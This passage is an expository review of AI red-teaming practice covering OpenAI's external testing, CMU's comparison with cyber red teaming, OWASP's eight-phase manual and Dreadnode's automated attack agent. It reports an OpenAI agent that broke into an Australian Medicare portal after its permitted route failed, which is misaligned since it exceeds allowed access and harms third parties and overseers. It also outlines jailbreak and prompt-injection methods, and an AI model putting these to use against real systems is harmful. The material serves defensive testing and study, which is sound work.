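The areas determine which experts to invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Scientists assessed whether the o1 models could help develop biological experiments. Language and background matter too. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's statement that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages,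 tested GPT-4o before its launch.

Ahmad and colleagues then match the version of the model to the purpose of the test.

| Version | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model may be able to do | It is hard to use and may understate later abilities |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses | It lacks the finished product's protections |
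| Unreleased model with model and system safeguards | Whether the layers of protection work together | It may lack account enforcement and misuse detection |
| Released product | How all the protections perform | Users already have access |

A misuse test may need to cover more than one version of the model. If a model refuses almost every request, testers learn little about how much help it could give once somebody gets around the refusals. Testing it without safeguards can show this, while testing the finished product shows how hard the safeguards are to beat.

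OpenAI doesn't always define harm beforehand. In exploratory work, it gives testers open-ended instructions, then decides whether an existing policy covers what they found. If not, it may write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice, a failure that a fixed list could easily have left out. The disadvantage is that OpenAI decides whether its own model's failures count as harm after it has seen them. Ahmad and colleagues themselves call for thresholds set by outsiders.

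They also warn that testers may spread a dangerous technique by recording it, or gain a business advantage from early access. They add that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

### Changes since the OpenAI paper

OpenAI has since given outside organisations more to do. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. By November 2025, OpenAI was also asking outsiders to review its evaluation methods, alongside independent tests and probing by subject experts. Reviewing the methods lets outsiders challenge OpenAI's definition of harm as well as its results.

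The targets have changed too. OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to look for security flaws in agent products such as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Scale's single-message test still works that way.

Agents also make the tests themselves riskier, so a team measuring whether a model could attack strangers now has to prevent it from doing so during the test. After incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, isolates them, handles credentials, and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

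## Carnegie Mellon's review of published red teaming: realistic attackers and agreed rules

A test that might reach other people's systems needs agreed limits before it starts. Cyber red teams, which attack an organisation's computers and networks with its permission, have long written such agreements. In 2024, Feffer and Sinha asked how AI red teaming related to cyber red teaming. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported that the published work of the two fields overlapped little, and argued that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming.

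### What 168 papers reported

The comparison covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and recorded which common stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

None of the 99 AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the system's owner agree on goals, scope and rules. None reported scanning a system to see which parts respond, analysing its vulnerabilities, or exploiting a flaw in ordinary software, but all reported an attack on an AI component. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

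Sinha and colleagues took these counts from a longer review by their university's Software Engineering Institute. Their own paper does not explain how the reviewers chose the papers, or how much an author had to write about a stage for that stage to count. Under a strict rule, a paper that mentioned its scope in one sentence could have counted as having no pre-engagement stage.

None of the 99 papers reported pre-engagement. If they were a random sample of the AI literature, the true share would probably be below about 3%. But the literature is a poor guide to what working teams do. A researcher who tries a new jailbreak on a public model has no client to agree a scope with. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* repeats some experts' observation that attacking a model through prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to traditional cyber red teaming. The count may therefore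 partly reflect a comparison between laboratory experiments and work for clients.

Professional teams have little reason to publish their contracts. But Microsoft's red team plans its operations by starting with the harm and working backwards, and in one of them it found a flaw in ordinary video software. So at least some AI red teams do the work that is missing from the 99 papers.

The count is better evidence of what a newcomer could learn from the literature than of what red teams do in practice. The literature covers many ways to attack a model but apparently contains very little on how to agree a scope. Researchers could study practice by surveying working red teams or examining a sample of their contracts with the clients' names removed.

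### One discipline or two

The argument for merging the fields is that an attacker will use the weakest part of a product, whether or not that part is AI. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not imitating that attacker.

Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red teams already have planning methods, legal agreements, ways of disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools. They think extending these to AI would be faster and cheaper than starting from scratch, and point out that cyber red teams have adapted before, to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* describes cyber red teaming as relatively mature and well understood, and AI red teaming as fuzzier.

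AI specialists would bring knowledge of failures that are hard to predict, explain or repair. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, but they have made little progress in preventing it. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance, as security databases do. For the email assistant, the class would be "obeys instructions in a stranger's message", and an invoice containing such instructions would be an instance. Blocking that invoice would stop one attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

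Critics of a merger with cybersecurity think AI is fundamentally different from other software. Some want separate centres for coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate reward programmes for the people who find them. They also fear that a merger would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of AI failures as opaque, unpredictable and sometimes impossible to patch. Their point about the weakest link is more convincing, and published cases support it. The intruder at McKinsey reached an AI system's instructions through an ordinary database flaw. In the theft of Gmail messages through the Comet browser, the weak point was the AI assistant, which misused logins that were working properly. A team with only one kind of expertise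 could easily have missed one of these problems.

The critics have a better case when there is no attacker. When a chatbot gives a grieving person bad advice, for example, a red team has no adversary to imitate. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists for harms of this kind, but a security department could still treat them as optional. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, but they acknowledge that its practices may not transfer because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them.

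A company could reasonably use one combined team for attacks on a product and give someone else explicit responsibility for accidents and psychological harm. No published trial has compared a combined team with two separate teams on the same product, so the case for merging rests on argument and individual examples.

### Profiles of likely attackers

Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for leaving their threat models implicit and for pursuing small gains in attack success rate without asking what harm would follow. They also criticise some teams for ignoring easier ways to get the same result, such as a web search. They advise teams to write down a specific threat model and keep to it throughout the engagement.

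The model should include profiles of the likely attackers. Planners would base these on threat intelligence, meaning evidence about what real attackers are doing, and on the system's own activity records. They would then update the profiles as new evidence came in. For the email assistant, three short profiles might look like this:

| Attacker | Goal | Access and resources | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
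| Fraudster | Get the company to pay a false invoice | Can send mail, and tries many companies cheaply | Scam messages that staff have reported |
| Intruder working for a competitor | Steal the customer list | Can send mail, and has weeks to spend on one company | Thefts from similar firms |
| Curious employee | Learn a colleague's salary | Has a valid login but little technical skill | Records of searches for payroll files |

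The profiles lead to different tests. The team should give the intruder time to study the assistant and refine an attack, but when simulating the fraudster it could send a few low-effort messages and move on. The employee doesn't need a malicious email.

Evidence for such profiles may be scarce. In *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's director of red teaming says that real attacks on AI have fortunately been rare so far, so defenders have less history to learn from than in ordinary security. Sinha and colleagues allow for speculative threats, especially in research, as long as the overall threat model stays grounded in reality. Marking which parts of a profile come from observed attacks and which are guesses would help the next team know what to check.

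Finally, they recommend ranking vulnerabilities by weighing the risk against the likelihood of exploitation. Suppose the company thinks the theft of its customer list would cost $2 million and has a 5% chance of happening this year, while a false invoice would cost $60,000 and has an 80% chance. Multiplying cost by chance gives $100,000 for the theft and $48,000 for the invoice, so the theft ranks first. But if the true chance of the theft is 2%, its figure falls to $40,000 and the invoice ranks first.

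Few companies could tell a 5% chance of harm from a 2% chance. Microsoft's rule of ranking harms by impact alone avoids this problem. But a team facing ten severe harms still has to decide where to begin, and even a rough estimate of likelihood can help.

### What real attackers did

The best-known evidence that researchers and attackers work differently predates today's AI products. Academic attacks on machine learning often use gradients, which measure how changing each part of an input would alter the model's output, to find the small changes most likely to fool the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals also used gradients.

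The researchers studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers to judge what a page looked like. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 most commonly imitated domains, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

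The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. The researchers counted 25 pages with a restyled company name, 23 with a blurred logo and 20 with cropping. Thirteen had no logo, and some combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradients, though only the attackers could have confirmed this.

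That conclusion is limited because the study drew only on pages that had left the detector uncertain. A sophisticated attack might well have fooled the detector completely, and a page that did so would not have gone to an analyst. The study is good evidence that attackers used simple tricks and that these often caused trouble, but weaker evidence that nobody used anything more advanced.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The winning pair succeeded with 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42, partly because they had waited to see how others did. The third-placed entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. An attacker profile should therefore record time and expertise as well as the number of attempts.

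A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive a person. In a later study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people a range of web pages, including some from the earlier set of 100. Participants spotted those real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the simple tricks used to evade the detector made the pages less convincing to people. But three of the four kinds of alteration that the researchers made themselves deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did.

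*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures. Both simple and more technical changes could undermine the detectors, and removing the logo was enough to defeat those that relied on logos. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still called gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical, because outsiders cannot see inside the model or query it. It supports this claim partly with an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence about what attackers do.

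These studies concern classifiers, and the effort needed to attack language models is different. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its gradients. Automation also lets attackers keep trying with little effort, as with the self-revising attacker in Perplexity's study of browser agents. The 2022 finding that attackers prefer easy methods probably still holds, but more methods are now easy. A current profile of an unskilled attacker should therefore include access to an AI agent.

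Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly criticise academic work for often studying a model in isolation, although companies use it as part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues had found the same tendency in 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of them included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention economics.

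### Rules of engagement

A red team can't ignore the owner's wishes as a realistic attacker would, so the rules of engagement set out how far it may go in imitating one. Sinha and colleagues want the host (the organisation under test) and the red team to agree these rules before testing starts. They divide the duties as follows.

| Subject | Host | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sets the scope, the attackers to imitate and the evidence its engineers need | Advises from experience, then follows the host's priorities and the chosen threat model |
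| Legal protection | Protects testers who act in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the limits |
| Disclosure | Sets a policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws according to that policy |
| Coordination with others affected | Agrees who will do it, and keeps the team informed | Does it if assigned, and otherwise may ask about progress |

The last row is easy to neglect when a contract has only two parties. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let outsiders extract a language model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented that.

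Sinha and colleagues also say that leading AI providers' usage policies often give good-faith security research no legal protection. A signed agreement also avoids arguments over permission, such as CodeWall's claim that McKinsey's disclosure policy had given it permission.

If the team must follow the host's priorities, the host could leave out the harms it would find most embarrassing. A simple remedy is to let the team report any serious problem it notices outside the scope, but not test it further.

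Google publishes some of its own rules. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google's AI red team starts an exercise by defining the attacker and the attacker's capabilities and goals. The team draws on Google's threat-intelligence groups, colleagues who test for abusive content, and research from Google DeepMind. When an attack on an AI system needs internal access, Google's traditional red team may help get it. This resembles the collaboration that Sinha and colleagues recommend.

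The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. It may never touch real customer data, even if it finds a flaw that would expose some, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack.

Google also requires a detailed log of everything the red team does. During the exercise, the log helps defenders tell the red team from a real intruder. Afterwards, the two sides compare it with what the defenders noticed to find out what they missed. The log also protects the testers, who can use it to show what they did and did not do.

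Smaller companies would have to adapt these rules. Google owns most of what it tests, but a company whose email assistant runs on another firm's model may need that firm's permission. The rules also ban bribery, which a real criminal might try, but the team can still test the consequences by starting with an employee's login, as if a bribe had worked. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't say how many exercises found serious problems, so their article doesn't show how well Google's rules work.

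### From the first idea to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming should start before there is a system to attack, although rules of engagement usually assume that one exists. They trace red teaming to the war games of the nineteenth-century Prussian army and see it as an exercise in challenging assumptions, which can begin before anyone has written any code. They propose "macro-level" testing of the whole system throughout its life and "micro-level" testing of the model.

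The macro level has seven stages. The questions below are a selection from their proposals, put in simpler terms.

| Stage | What the red team might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI, and what must the system never do? |
| Design | How could the parts interact badly, or users come to rely on the system too much? |
| Data | Whom do the data leave out, and could someone tamper with them? |
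| Development | Could an outside software component or a development tool let an attacker in? |
| Deployment | What happens if an update fails or demand suddenly rises? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice the system gradually getting worse? |
| Retirement | What remains in the backups, and what still depends on the old system? |

At the micro level, testers look for the limits of the model's abilities, unusual cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks that could later appear in use. Findings at each level are meant to guide work at the other. For example, if testers find that the email assistant's model confuses people with similar names, the designers might require confirmation before the assistant sends anything. If the designers connect the assistant to payroll, the testers know to try salary questions.

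Retirement is the most useful addition because plans for a new product rarely cover it. A company that replaces its email assistant may leave years of private messages in a backup, or a working access key on a server nobody monitors any more.

The proposal stretches the meaning of red teaming considerably. Asking whether a project needs AI and checking for falling accuracy are ordinary management and maintenance. A team that had to do all of it might have little time left for attacks. A company that buys a finished model also cannot inspect much of the data or development work, although it can question the supplier. The seven stages are probably more useful as a list of occasions for someone independent to challenge the plan. Majumdar and colleagues do not report a trial of the framework, and they acknowledge that it would need organisational changes and better tools.

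### An agent as the threat actor

An AI system can also cause harm outside the company before it is released. Sinha and colleagues point out that when an agent acts against its developer's intentions, the software becomes the adversary. They compare this to an insider threat, in which someone misuses legitimate access. In September 2025 they wrote that such systems appeared to pose very little risk or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. Nine months later, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

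Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June 2026 the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without an account or password.

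*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the Australian government's statement that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) describes three more government systems as "potentially compromised", which is a much weaker claim than a confirmed breach.

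The insider comparison fits OpenAI's side of the incident, because OpenAI ran the agent and gave it a task, much as an employer does with staff. To Services Australia, the agent was an outsider with no login. The two organisations would therefore need different threat models for the same event. OpenAI's should cover what its own agents might do to third parties, while the agency's should include an intruder that is only trying to complete a research task.

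Some defences against human insiders also suit agents. A company can restrict an agent to the access its task requires, record its actions and require a person to approve dangerous ones. Background checks and the threat of dismissal work poorly on agents, because the checks look for debts, grudges or a criminal record, and dismissal deters only someone who wants to keep a job. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agent had a motive beyond its assigned task.

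A profile of an agent should therefore record its task, tools, permissions and safeguards, as well as what it tends to do when it can't complete the task by permitted means. The last item matters because the agent broke into the portal after failing to get data elsewhere. A red team could recreate that situation in a closed environment by giving an agent an ordinary task and blocking the permitted route. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem.

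Such a test has to be properly isolated, especially when the agent lacks its usual safeguards. A rule like Google's, which limits testing to systems the company owns, protects outsiders only if technical barriers enforce it on both the agent and the human testers.

OpenAI's monitoring did not lead to a timely warning. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Logs on that scale help during an incident only if something alerts a person while the agent is still running.

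OpenAI did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

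Services Australia had never agreed to be tested, so it had no rules of engagement and no named contact at OpenAI. A company that gives an agent internet access should decide beforehand who will warn an affected third party, how quickly, and how to reach them if nobody answers the first message.

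## OWASP's manual and automated testing: what a standard procedure covers

Published research on AI red teaming offers little guidance on agreeing a scope with a system's owner. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) now provides a ready-made procedure for this in its red-teaming manual, published in October 2026. The manual divides an engagement into eight phases, starting with planning. Software is taking over some of the later work. In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode reported that an AI agent had turned 68 plain-language goals into 674 attacks in about three hours.

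### From guide to manual

According to OWASP (2026), the non-profit's GenAI Security Project has more than 30,000 members, and its sponsors include the security companies F5 and WitnessAI.

The project published OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) in January of that year as an introductory primer and promised more practical papers later. The guide divides testing into four areas:

- **Model:** bias, harmful output, resistance to attack, and the security of the training process.
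- **Implementation:** the filters and instructions around the model, and the documents it retrieves.
- **System:** the other software, the suppliers and the servers.
- **Runtime:** what happens when people, business processes or other AI agents rely on the output.

The guide lists five deliverables for the model area, including a vulnerability report and an analysis of ethics and bias. A company that rents its model from a provider could not complete all of them.

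In March 2026 OWASP (2026) added criteria for judging companies and tools that offer AI red teaming. It had opened a draft of the manual for public comment by 1 July and released version 1.0 on 20 October. The guide mainly covers where to look for problems, while the manual sets out what to do and in what order. Both belong to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative, which aims to provide "a standardized methodology".

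### The eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the July draft. OWASP may have changed some details before October.

NeuralTrust's account describes what testers do but does not list the documents they must produce. The table applies four of the phases to the email assistant, with example documents in the last column.

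| Phase | What the team needs | What it decides | What it could write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The owner's priorities and people with the right skills | Objectives, team members and rules of engagement | A signed scope that limits tests to dummy mailboxes |
| Reconnaissance | Public material and permission to probe the assistant | What to assume about its design and defences | A profile of the assistant, with guesses marked as guesses |
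| Attack surface mapping | The profile, plus any design documents the owner shares | Which routes to test, and with which known attacks | A data flow diagram and a list of tests |
| Impact assessment | Records of the successful attacks | How far the harm extends and how severe it is | A list of the data exposed, with a severity rating |

OWASP's 2025 guide gives more detail on planning. It advises teams to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. It also says legal, risk and security staff should agree in advance on performance thresholds and on whom to alert when testers find something serious.

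The thresholds matter because a language model makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. OWASP asks how a tester could distinguish an attacker's damage from the ordinary errors of a model that is right about 90% of the time. For the email assistant, the team could first count how often it sends mail to the wrong person in normal use. If it misdirects 2 of 100 ordinary messages, then 3 misdirected messages in 100 attacks would be weak evidence that the attacks worked.

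Planners also decide how much knowledge and access testers start with. According to the guide, black-box testing does not suit every product. When an assistant is closely tied to a company's other systems, it may be more useful to give testers partial knowledge of the design, or to start from an "assumed breach", as if an attacker had already got in.

In the reconnaissance phase, testers learn about the system from its behaviour as well as from public sources. For example, NeuralTrust describes inferring which model family powers a product from how it refuses unsafe requests. This requires sending requests to the product, so the rules of engagement should already allow it. The result is only a guess, since the refusal may have come from a separate filter.

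The guide goes further and suggests investigating the model's internal structure, down to the number of layers. This could help a team attack an open-weight model, but it would be a poor use of time for a team testing whether a rented model will forward the customer list. The provider is unlikely to disclose such details, and the test does not require them.

The team then maps every point where someone could reach or influence the system, along with its trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails. It adds known attacks from catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS only after this mapping. This order helps the team discard attacks that do not apply, such as instructions hidden in pictures if the email assistant cannot open images.

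In the impact phase, after the attacks, testers determine what data was exposed and how far the damage could spread, and rate each finding's severity on a consistent scale. The other four phases cover carrying out the attacks, checking whether a compromise lasts or spreads, scoring and reporting the results, and turning successful attacks into repeatable tests and alerts.

### Where impact comes in the order

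Impact assessment is the sixth phase in the manual, whereas Microsoft plans backwards from the impact. "Impact" can mean the harm a team sets out to look for or the harm it finds, and the harm it finds can be measured only after the attack. The two approaches therefore conflict only if a team can follow the manual and finish planning without naming a harm.

NeuralTrust says that teams define objectives in the planning phase, but doesn't say whether an objective has to name a harm. "Test the assistant for prompt injection" and "find out whether an outsider can get the customer list" are both objectives, but only the second names a harm.

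OWASP seems to have the second kind in mind. Its 2025 guide tells teams to define the intended outcomes "up front" and gives stealing critical data and disrupting an important business process as examples. It also recommends asking owners what they fear most, such as the theft of a custom model. In the July draft, the exploitation phase groups attacks by the kind of harm they target, so a team would need to identify some harms before it reached the impact phase. The testing advice in the AI Exchange, another OWASP project, follows a similar order, with objectives and scope first and risk assessment after the tests (OWASP).

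A team could still follow all eight phases with a vague objective, get the assistant to do something odd, and only then look for a reason it matters. Planners can prevent this by writing the feared impacts into the scope and comparing them with the results in the sixth phase. If the team was looking for the customer list and also reached payroll records, the comparison would show that the threat model was incomplete.

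The procedure is less suited to accidents, because exploitation and persistence are things an intruder does, although the 2025 guide also asks teams to consider affected users and counts the model as a possible adversary. A team testing for accidents could keep the planning, mapping and impact phases but would have to replace the attacks with realistic everyday use.

### An agent that assembles the tests

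*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by Dreadnode, where all three work. They argue that red teamers spend too much time on programming. With tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which Dheekonda helped write, a tester has to choose attack methods, write code to combine them, and interpret the output. If the attack fails, the tester often has to build another.

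The tester types an objective into Dreadnode's agent in ordinary language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways of transforming a request, such as translating it or putting it in code. It then writes a program to carry out the attack, runs it and produces a report. The tester can then ask it to try another method against the same target.

The case study tested Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, on 68 goals concerning harmful content, fairness and bias. The agent used three attack methods and tried each request in its original wording and four transformed versions. In each attack, an attacker model wrote a request, a judge scored the reply from 0 to 1, and the attacker used the score to improve its next attempt. The 674 attacks took 7,727 trials, or about 11 per attack. The test took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code.

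The agent's goals came from datasets that Dreadnode had already prepared, and a person told it what to test, so the agent did not decide which harms mattered. Much of the planning was finished before the three hours began. The target was also a bare model with no mailbox, database or tools, so the team had little to map. In terms of OWASP's manual, the agent saved time mainly on exploitation and reporting.

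### What the 85% measures

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85% without giving a formula. Their own totals support three different rates.

| What counts as a success | Attacks | Share of the 674 |
|---|---|---|
| The model fully complied | 401 | 59.5% |
| The model fully or partly complied | 421 | 62.5% |
| The platform recorded a "finding" | 573 | 85% |

The platform classed the remaining 253 attacks as refusals. Since only 421 attacks produced any compliance, at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. The platform also rated 152 findings as low severity, so these were probably the refusals. Some of them may have contained something useful to an attacker, but the paper does not explain why they counted as findings. The model therefore did what the attacker wanted in fewer than 85% of attacks.

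The paper also gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. These can't average to 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals on which each method succeeded at least once. None of the figures is the chance that a single message will get a harmful reply, because the attacker could revise its request several times.

The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can report problems that do not exist, overstate their severity, or score a reply full of safety warnings as a complete success. Their platform lets people correct the judge's decisions and then recalculates the totals. They do not report how many decisions anyone checked or changed in the case study.

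Severity depends on the goal's category and the judge's score. For example, a job advertisement for a software engineer that used gendered language received the maximum score and a "high" rating. The rating would be the same whether a recruiter checked every advertisement or the company published them automatically. The rating measures how far the model went towards the goal, while OWASP's impact phase would also have to cover what happened to the advertisement next.

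Even with these problems, 401 full successes in three hours is strong evidence that Llama Scout's own safeguards were weak, unless the judge was wrong most of the time. The reported success rate was still 80% in tests with no transformation of the request. A developer could use the results to decide where the model needs more safety training.

The paper has weaker evidence for its other claim, that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. No human team did the same job for comparison, and Dheekonda and colleagues did not test whether the agent chose attacks as well as an expert would. They say a full engagement would take longer than the case study, but that in their experience even comprehensive ones take only days.

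They also cite an earlier study, which Pearce and Landers worked on too, of 214,271 attack attempts across 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. This is a considerable advantage on challenges that have already been set, but it does not show that automation helps a team choose what to test.

OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) also suggests that people still matter during the attacks. It reports tests of human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate the need for it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. A red team testing whether defenders would notice a careful intruder should therefore be cautious about leaving the whole attack to an agent.

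### A shared method or a tailored plan

The main argument for a standard procedure is that teams are less likely to forget something. In OWASP's persistence phase, for example, every team must check whether a planted instruction survives into the next conversation. HiddenLayer's *AI Red Teaming Best Practices* praises the 2025 guide for "ensuring consistency and thoroughness across engagements", and NeuralTrust says that organisations no longer have to invent their own approach. This should help small companies most, which are the least likely to have an experienced planner.

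Both companies sell AI security products, and the manual's appendix includes an attack technique that NeuralTrust developed, so they have reason to be enthusiastic. Neither reports a trial in which teams using the procedure found more than teams without it.

A standard could also make reports easier to compare. NeuralTrust says the draft's reporting phase includes attack success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Readers could see from *k* how many tries the attacker had. But two teams can report the same metrics and still define success differently, as the three possible rates for Llama Scout show. Their results are comparable only if they also agree on the target, the goals and the rules for judging a reply.

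Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also has its own step-by-step guide, which covers testing before and after release.

The usual objection to standard procedures is that teams start working through the checklist instead of testing the product. OWASP's 2025 guide could allow this, since it says its bulleted list of techniques might be sufficient for many organisations. Automated reports add to the risk. Dreadnode's platform labels each finding under frameworks from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Google, so one successful jailbreak can appear under all four. A manager might mistake this for broad coverage when the team has tested only a bare model.

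Automation may also influence which goals planners choose. "Get the model to write a phishing email" needs only a prompt and a judge, and an agent can try it hundreds of times. "Find out whether the assistant leaks customer records during a normal week" needs a copy of the company's mail system, planted records and someone who understands how the sales team works. If a client judges the team by the number of attacks it runs, the phishing goal will look more worthwhile. There is no good measurement of how often this happens, but all of the Llama Scout goals were easy to automate.

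Defenders of these methods can answer that the procedure sets the order of the work and leaves its content to the planners. When it announced the guide, OWASP (2025) told readers to adapt the checklists to their own environment. In the guide itself, OWASP says that a threat model should reflect an organisation's users and its social, political and cultural setting, and that owners should help choose the targets.

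Dheekonda and colleagues reply that automation moves human judgement to where it is most useful. If the agent handles the programming, testers can spend their time deciding what to probe and which risks are acceptable. They add that the agent's catalogue includes attacks on tools and multi-agent systems, so it is not limited to harmful text. However, the case study does not test those attacks, and a team could just as easily spend the saved time running more of the same tests.

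These replies are reasonable, but they depend on planners doing the tailoring. OWASP's phases are a good way to check a plan for gaps once the team has written goals for the product. A client can ask the team which of its goals would make no sense for another company's assistant. If there are none, the team has probably done little planning for this product.
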